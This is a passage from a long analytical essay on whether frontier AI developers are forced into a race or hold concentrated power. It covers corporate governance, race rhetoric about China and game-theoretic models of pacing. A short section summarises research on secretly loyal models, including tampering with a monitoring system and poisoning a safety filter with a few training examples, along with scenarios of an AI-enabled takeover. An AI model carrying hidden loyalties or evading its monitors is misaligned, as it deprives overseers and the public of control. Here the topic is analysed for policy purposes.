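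Another Financial Express article puts each founder's holding after the sale at about 3.2 percent of the Class A stock, so the seven together own roughly 22 percent of that stock. With the special share, they cast about 61 percent of the votes. If Founder LLC decides by simple majority, four founders can decide a general shareholder vote.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and do not run the business from day to day. Amodei cites the trust as an example of the separation of power he thinks AI companies need, and adds that the industry should look for arrangements that go further.

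Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. This pledge gives directors a reason to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. It doesn't specify how much profit to give up, so it mostly adds to the discretion of whoever is in charge.

The founders' control could end. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Until then, outside shareholders who want Anthropic to release models faster can't win a general vote without support from some of the founders.

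Each Anthropic founder sold about 3.4 million shares at the offering price of $83, for some $280 million, and kept a holding worth roughly $23 billion at the end of the first day of trading. If investors sold their shares and the price fell, the founders would lose a great deal of money and Anthropic would find it harder to raise more. The listing left the founders with secure voting control, but they can now see daily, in the share price, what investors think of their decisions.

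Legal control may also mean little if people won't accept how it is used, as OpenAI's board discovered in November 2023. The nonprofit board, which then controlled OpenAI, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board could not run the company without the staff and the investor who supported him, and he returned within days. Most of the original board left, and several prominent safety researchers later left too, as Governance Intelligence recounts.

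This episode fits both views. The board gave way to people who could take talent and money elsewhere, as the constraint view would predict. But it also left one man in a stronger position than the board meant to supervise him. A paper summarised by Governance Intelligence concludes that the attempt endangered investors' money and weakened the safety mission the directors were trying to protect.

Anthropic's trust could run into a similar problem. Its trustees could elect a board that dismissed Amodei, but the staff and his co-founders might side with him. Investors were also reportedly able to remove the trust's mission-focused guardians by a supermajority vote, an arrangement the paper calls a "kill switch". If that arrangement survived the listing and the founders' special share counts in such a vote, outside investors could no longer use the arrangement on their own.

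### From market power to political power

Who controls a company becomes a political question if its AI can do the work that a ruler needs other people to do. A traditional coup depends on soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to take part. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove much of this protection. They were especially worried about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

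The danger of open loyalty is clearest in an army. Amodei imagines automated drones carrying out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. This danger comes mainly from governments, but he points out that companies such as the East India Company have captured states or behaved like them. He concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

A secretly loyal model would behave normally in most situations while favouring a particular person or organisation. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process might also tamper with the system that monitors the model. It cites an experiment in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter.

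*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have exclusive, unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without oversight, they gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a similar scenario in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) and calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could effectively become dictator of the world.

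Hadshar has since argued that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi, she describes a small elite whose AI workforces act so quickly and effectively that laws, elections and strikes still exist but no longer restrain it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* begins its scenario with a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems become as good as human scientists at AI research in 2029. Both scenarios rely heavily on AI doing work that now requires many people.

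These are scenarios, and nobody has yet seized a country this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration doesn't establish a catastrophe unless one can also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The paper adds that spreading AI more widely isn't automatically safe, because powerful capabilities may then be harder to monitor.

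The exclusive-access scenario is hard to believe while several firms have similar systems and the US government can get a model withdrawn. It becomes more plausible if the feedback loop gives one developer a very large lead. Secret loyalties depend less on a lead, so competition protects people less against them than against exclusive access. A widely used model could serve whoever it was secretly loyal to even if rivals sold equally good ones.

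### Whether size means freedom

One objection to the concentrated-power view is that a large company isn't necessarily free to do as it likes. Anthropic's valuation depends on investors' expectation that it will keep growing. A company worth $2 trillion may therefore have less freedom than one with no such expectations to meet.

Those who think the developers hold the power can answer that Anthropic withheld Mythos from customers who wanted to buy it and kept several governments waiting. This is convincing evidence that Anthropic chose who got access, but it doesn't show that the company was free to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic could still use Mythos and provide it to selected organisations, and some critics cited by BetaKit thought the restriction was a marketing ploy to make the technology seem indispensable. If they were even partly right, turning customers away may have done Anthropic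 little harm.

But the objection doesn't address all of the critics' complaint, because a firm whose competitors leave it little choice can still have great power over the people who depend on it. A landlord with heavy debts may have to raise the rent, and the tenants still have to pay it. Similarly, a European bank without access to Mythos was in much the same position whether Anthropic had restricted access freely or under pressure. Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators may eventually have to treat developers somewhat like electricity companies and require them to serve similar customers on similar terms. The case for such a rule depends on how much customers need the service, so it would hold even if competition left developers very little choice.

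## Views on which both are true, or the race is chosen

The constraint view and the concentrated-power view can both be true. Some people think the leading firms could slow AI development together, although none could do it alone. Others think the pressure to race comes partly from talk about a race, or from the power each competitor hopes to win.

### Strong together, weak apart

Amodei's plan for pacing rests on the idea that a few firms could do jointly what none of them can do separately. The argument runs roughly as follows:

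1. Each leading developer is only months ahead of the next, so by waiting alone it can delay a new capability by a few months at most.
2. Only a few firms are near the front.
3. If those few slow down together, none of them loses ground to another.
4. The capability then arrives when the first firm outside the agreement reaches it, so the group can gain as much time as its lead over outsiders.

Suppose the leading firm is two months ahead of the second, and the American firms as a group are six months ahead of the nearest Chinese developer. The leader can then delay a capability by two months on its own, or by six if the other American firms join it. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. If he is right, even an agreement between those two could make a difference.

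Each company also has to believe that the others will keep to the agreement. John Schulman said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish "common knowledge" that AI companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows and knows that the others know. If companies are each willing to slow down as long as their rivals do, they need to know this about one another. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. He expects this to go better if each company has permanent outside evaluators who can check what it does.

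Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that American firms could steer the race even if they acted together. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for exceeds that lead. Lifland concludes that the world probably needs an international agreement.

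Amodei can reply that the lead isn't fixed, because Chinese developers that learn from American models might slow down too. According to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*, he also argues that the United States would give up little by slowing self-improving AI from extremely fast to somewhat fast. Lifland estimates that making American firms wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are uncertain medians from a model that assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. The delays fit within the American lead but are much shorter than Lifland thinks is necessary.

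What the firms agree to do also matters. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Such an agreement would protect the public from some dangerous products but might gain little time.

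If this position is right, a delay by one firm should barely change when a capability arrives, while an agreement among three or four should change it by months. Someone who thinks each leading firm is powerful by itself would expect the single delay to matter more, and someone who thinks competition is too strong for any small group would expect the agreement to fail too. Firms would also take steps together that they refuse to take alone. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is only weak evidence for this, because admitting evaluators slows a firm much less than delaying training does.

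### A race made by talk

Firms that make an agreement take the pressure on them as given and try to relieve it. Some researchers think people create part of that pressure by describing a race and then acting on the description. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of describing AI development as a race separately from the risks of an actual race. These risks included weaker safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the race was at least partly real, since research groups were already competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced ambitious goals.

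Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, later took a stronger position. In 2025 he concluded that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed it racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. He has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it could make itself true:

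1. American companies and officials say that China is racing to AGI.
2. People who believe this speed up American development and resist rules that might slow it.
3. Chinese leaders see the Americans racing and decide that they must race too.
4. Their response seems to confirm what the Americans believed.

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, reports that Altman, who wanted billions in government funding for OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its later advice to the Trump administration,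 OpenAI cited China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

China's main national AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously, and the government has not tried to gather the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would need. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A government could keep such an effort secret, though a very large one would be hard to hide.

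There is less evidence for the third step, in which Chinese leaders respond. The best evidence in Transformer's account is a remark by a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai. The participant said that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

A good objection to the claim that talk created the whole race is that companies compete for customers whatever anyone says about China. Users who preferred OpenAI's models to Anthropic's did not choose them because of geopolitics. But talk about China may still explain why governments, including President Trump's, leave the commercial race alone. If fear of China prevents a common rule, then this talk helps to keep real commercial pressure in place.

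How could anyone tell a believed race from a real one? The essay *AI as a Trojan horse race* distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which going fast is each one's best selfish move. The difference matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others, and to give up on persuading rivals to slow down. The speed of development can't settle it, since people would hurry in either case. Three other kinds of evidence are more useful:

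- What happens to those who slow down. If they lose customers or security, the pressure is real.
- What rivals are doing. Their plans and spending may not match what others say about them.
- How people respond to good news about a rival. If officials learned that China was holding back and still refused to slow down, fear of China was probably not their main reason for racing.

The commercial race looks real on the first test, while the race between the two governments to reach AGI looks at least exaggerated on the second. The third test has hardly been tried. These tests work less well over time, because a firm that signs contracts out of a mistaken belief still has to pay for them.

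Transformer's history shows that US officials have used the race with China to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials cited it as a reason to restrict sales of advanced chips, while some of Trump's officials cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible. The Biden officials feared that China would reach AGI first, whereas those Trump officials feared that the world would come to depend on Chinese technology. Even allowing for that difference, the race doesn't leave governments with only one option.

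If talk of a race matters this much, the pressure should rise and fall with beliefs about rivals, even when the market and the models stay the same. For example, credible evidence of Chinese restraint would make limits on American firms easier to pass. Such evidence would make little difference if commercial pressure alone set the pace, or if the firms were doing as they pleased.

### The prize for the winner

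Good news about a rival might not be enough if winning is valuable in itself. Rendall and colleagues warn that the hope of global dominance could set off intense competition between the United States and China. In the terms of this debate, the constraint that firms and states feel today and the concentration of power that people fear tomorrow are then parts of one process:

1. People expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to dominate everyone else.
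2. Coming second therefore looks disastrous, so each competitor hurries and accepts more risk.
3. The hurry leaves each of them little room to choose.
4. If one of them wins, it escapes the pressure and holds the power that the others feared.

Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds that the early writings of both Amodei and Altman express a deep conviction that the winner takes all. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a country of ten million Nobel-level minds and said it would bring a lot of power, including in defence. These remarks show that both men expected the prize to be large, but not that this is why their companies hurry.

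Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They focus mainly on states. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise them twice. The payoffs are given as numbers, but only their order is meant to matter.

| What happens | Payoff to one side, as supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of racing | After doubting the prize |
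|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), but both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

The first revision lowers the payoff when both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including deliberate misuse and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Making AI act as its developers intend would by itself remove only one of these, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. Racing also leaves less time for that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

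The second revision lowers the payoff for racing alone, because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the rest unless it was many generations of AI ahead. Rivals could sabotage its data centres or steal its models, since AI companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead could grow, but so would the risk that nobody controlled the result.

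Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct only in a strict sense. In the last column, a side that races does equally well if the other holds back (3 either way) and better if the other races (1 against 0), so the slightest doubt about the other side is a reason to race. This would change only if the prize shrank further. If racing alone were worth 2, a side would do better to hold back as long as it thought the other was less than 50 percent likely to race. Each side's choice would then depend on its beliefs about the other, and talk of a race can do the most damage in that situation.

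But the last column may overstate the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing is much less terrible if the winner can't dominate, because the loser may catch up. The 0 for the side that holds back alone should then rise as well. If it rose above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to, and that verifiable agreements, or perhaps threats to disable dangerous AI projects, could persuade a rival to hold back.

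The gap between coming first and coming second drives the race more than the total at stake does. According to Karpf, Anthropic boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. If several firms can share that market, a firm that is second for a few months loses little of it, but if the leader takes nearly everything, those months could matter enormously. A promise to share the gains, or legal limits on what a winner could do with its power, should therefore slow the race, and formal models can estimate by how much. But a firm close to winning has the strongest reason to break such a promise.

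One objection is that many people race without believing in a decisive prize. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", yet the administration he advised still wanted to win. Defenders of the theory can answer that the administration had another prize in mind. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI official, described victory as a world that runs on American technology. But if any goal can count as the prize, the theory explains very little. It accounts more convincingly for the fear that China will build AGI first than for companies releasing new models every few weeks, which ordinary profit is enough to explain.

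If it became clear that no lead could last, because rivals could always copy or steal the best model, the constraint view predicts more pressure and less caution, since rivals would be closer. Unusually, the prize theory predicts that competitors should spend less on getting there first, because closer rivals also make winning less valuable. The theory also implies that firms will become less willing to wait as they approach the decisive capability. Amodei's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence against this, since he called for a slowdown just as AI was beginning to help build its successors. But he mostly asked for a slowdown that would preserve Anthropic's commercial position and the American lead, which someone who still hoped to win could also support.

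## What models of a race say about one firm's freedom

How cautious a firm can be depends on how far ahead it is, what the winner gains and how its rivals would respond. Formal models express these conditions in equations. Several players choose how fast or how safely to develop AI, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. These models are useful mainly for working out what would have to be true for a firm to have no choice. They can't show how Anthropic or OpenAI make decisions.

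### A lead as a budget for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

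A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much it dislikes losing to that rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams all know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The payoffs then limit how safe the leader can be without losing:

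1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can finish first only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning this way is therefore less than *s* − Δ.
2. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the runner-up expects *s*(1 − *e*).
3. The runner-up holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which is true when *s* is at most Δ/*e*.

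The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 allow a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

The formula divides the leader's head start by the time complete safety would add. If complete safety would slow a developer by a year and the leader is three months ahead, its lead is 0.25, and at maximum enmity it can take a quarter of the full precautions without falling behind. If complete safety took only three months, the same lead would leave time for all of them. It is therefore hard to judge a firm's freedom from a lead of "a few months" without an estimate of how long the precautions would take.

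The runner-up's enmity, or how much it minds losing, limits the leader's room for caution. Caring deeply about safety doesn't give the leader more room, but the leader could gain some if the runner-up came to mind losing less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects for this reason.

Knowing more about one another also makes the teams in this model less safe. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two fully informed teams and 83 percent with five. If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, the chances are 50 and 80 percent. Informed teams cut their precautions most when they see that the race is close, and extra teams make a close race more likely. But each team chooses its safety level only once, so none can respond to a rival's choice.

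### Two firms that can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, start from Amodei's September call for pacing and ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1.

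There is no danger while the more capable firm is below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm *i* earns exp(α*Aᵢ* − β*Aⱼ*), where *Aᵢ* is its own capability and *Aⱼ* its rival's. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

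Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other advance exactly as fast as safety does. If they are slightly ahead of safety, they pause, but if they are far ahead, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait for the other firm.

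Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.30 a year, β is 0.20, and safety advances half as fast as capability can (*g* = 0.5). If both firms race, their profits grow at 0.30 − 0.20 = 10 percent a year. If both pace, they advance half as fast and profits grow at 5 percent. Racing is therefore better for the firms as long as the hazard stays below 5 percent a year. In general, joint pacing becomes better for them once the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β).

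A second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it avoids the hazard for a while, but it gives up the full growth rate α on the progress it forgoes because its rival does not slow down too. Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 15 percent a year in the example.

| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | In the example | What the firms can settle into |
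|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 15% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

These cutoffs are simplest when the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

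When the hazard is low, both firms gain more by racing together than by pacing together, so competition isn't forcing them into a race they would jointly avoid. The two firms in the example prefer to race together even at a constant hazard of 4 percent a year, which gives about a 33 percent chance of a disaster within ten years. They are ignoring the harm to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which took some of that harm into account would pace more readily. The hazard at which both firms would prefer to pace together also rises with the growth at stake. If racing together raised profits at a rate of 100 percent a year, the hazard would have to reach 50 percent a year.

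The middle row of the table is closest to the constraint view. Both firms would earn more by pacing together, yet both may race, because one firm can't bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone. In a numerical example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader considers pacing until its rival catches up. If the rival will race throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing immediately. It therefore races, although slowing down would have cost it only 1.5 percent of its expected profits. A firm that placed even a modest value on safety for its own sake would have accepted that loss.

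Pacing can last if each firm expects the other to respond to a breach. For example, each could pace as long as the other does and race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under fairly general conditions, this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. In the middle region, then, the firms lack only a shared expectation that pacing will continue, which is close to the common knowledge that Schulman wanted.

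Threats work less well when progress is hidden. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profits. So pacing holds in the middle region only if the lag is below some maximum.

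Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the invented numbers above and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, puts that maximum at about one year when the hazard is 6 percent and nearly six years when it is 10 percent. AI companies' finances move much faster than this example. If every rate in it were ten times as high, the one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for about four months. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models, as Amodei proposes, would shorten the lag.

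Information thus helps in this model, although it does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they learn. A firm is tempted to hurry when it knows a rival is close, but less so if it also knows the rival would notice and retaliate.

Higher danger also favours pacing here, though not every modeller accepts this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a catastrophe does not deter a race, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy. That is plausible if a firm expects the same disaster whoever goes first, but less so for a clear leader, which can reduce the danger for a time by waiting.

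### A race fitted to a forecast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much slower the leading firms would go if one rule bound them all. It considers three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by about 2.5.

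In one model, racing laboratories use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would cut the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule could add at most a year, which is the lower end of the extra time Amodei hopes for, the chance would still be 47 percent.

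Gan compares the situations by how much one more month of delay must improve safety for a laboratory to accept it. Under the common rule, the month need only lower the total hazard of the takeoff by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting the profits later. A racing laboratory needs a reduction of 8.3 points. It carries only a third of the loss, so it counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, which raises the required reduction from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The risk of losing the prize adds the other 7.5.

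Gan then removes these two causes of haste one at a time. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule achieves. But if each laboratory first took the full hazard of its own research into account, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then account for only 39 percent of the improvement. The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the improvement. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent when removed first, 20 percent when removed second, and 44 percent on average.

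These percentages can't show that competition makes real developers hurry. The 50 percent research share, like the 18 months and the 75 percent, belongs to a scenario that draws on the AI Futures Project. Gan does not derive the share from anything known about the firms, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would pick exactly that share. If developers in fact race because their founders enjoy it or believe it is their mission, the same procedure would still attribute their haste to the contest, because the model has no other way to account for it. Gan acknowledges that the fitting largely determines how much of the 8.3 points comes from the contest.

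The calibration also fails in some cases that many people would find realistic. If a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or carries a chance of catastrophe below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were between 5 and 10 percent. Those surveys did not assume a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates aren't strictly comparable with the 11.8 percent threshold, but someone who puts the danger in that 5 to 10 percent range can't use this calibration.

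In the more informative calculation, Gan holds only one laboratory to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three were restrained | Part of the common rule's gain achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

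Gan concludes that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. For the same reason, the model predicts that the White House's voluntary September accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, will not slow the race. Still, a cut from 75 to 57 percent is a large effect, and a strict version of the replacement argument implies that one firm would have no effect.

Most of that cut comes from Gan's assumption that each laboratory carries a third of the total hazard, so one that almost stops removes nearly a third of it whatever the others do. That alone would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61 percent, and the rivals' slowdown accounts for the other four points. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so if two firms are level and one pauses while the other continues, the danger stays the same. Gan's assumption suits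 accidents that could happen separately at each company, while Fudenberg and Koh's suits a danger that begins once any firm reaches some capability.

The table doesn't show how much a laboratory loses by restraining itself, but readers can calculate this from Gan's formulas. A laboratory that cuts research to 10 percent finishes almost ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 19 percent. But its expected value falls by only about 2 percent, because everyone is more likely to survive. If it cuts research to 0.06 percent, it loses about a fifth of its expected value and has almost no chance of winning the prize.

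So even if the contest is strong enough to produce the assumed race, a firm could be considerably more careful and lose little. This result generously assumes that a firm that loses the contest still owns something worth a third of the prize, and that it never runs out of money while it waits.

### How rivals respond, and how many there are

The replacement argument depends on rivals keeping their speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and its results count against this assumption. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors teach. The resulting race is safer and can leave every firm better off.

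In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, which leaves it with less to gain from extra speed if the prize is large enough compared with what a laboratory has anyway. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down a little. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory has without it, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary for three laboratories, so small acts of restraint barely affect the rivals in it.

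Modellers also disagree about whether more competitors leave each firm less freedom. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. In Gan's main calculation, two racing laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely.

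Polborn (2025) had reached nearly the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless, perhaps because each has a smaller chance of winning. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the disagreement comes more from how the models are set up than from the modellers' opinions.

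In Polborn's earlier model, all players end up equally reckless, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of recklessness can last. A careful firm's freedom would then depend on its most reckless rival, even if most of its rivals were careful too.

The 2026 paper also formalizes the constraint view's strongest claim. In its model, when the number of firms is above a critical level, all of them race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Below that level, firms race because they expect to benefit from AGI, so an observer who saw only the racing couldn't tell which motive was behind it.

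Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may make the race safer, because a firm can then pursue both speed and precautions. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support rules for the whole industry because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. On this reading, Amodei's call for a federal law is consistent with Anthropic's self-interest, but a public-spirited executive under pressure would also ask for one.

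### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people placed in a race behave as the models assume. Participants recruited online were paired as two companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players shared it.

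Players risked only their own earnings. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. One reason may be that a single unsafe round could win the race at little risk. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always played Safe, it would secure the prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even in the 90 percent group.

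They then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their opponent. In the fullest versions of the analysis, a player who had just played Safe had 84 to 90 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, the chance of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50 to about 65 percent.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In a version that left out each player's first choice, the reduction was about 21 percent and not significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. Simpler versions that averaged over these situations also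 found no sign that players who were behind took more risks.

The findings about copying and falling behind both come from a search done after the original predictions had failed. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these findings are associations, since every choice depends on the whole history of the game. Their model explains little of the variation in what people did (a pseudo-R² of 0.04, where 0.2 would be a very good fit). The participants were individuals playing for small stakes who could harm only themselves, whereas a developer's managers answer to investors and may endanger everyone.

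Copying could also spread caution, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had played Safe. If companies behaved similarly, one firm's caution would encourage some caution in its rivals, which would partly weaken the replacement argument. But a laboratory game between strangers is weak evidence that companies behave this way.

### What the models share and leave out

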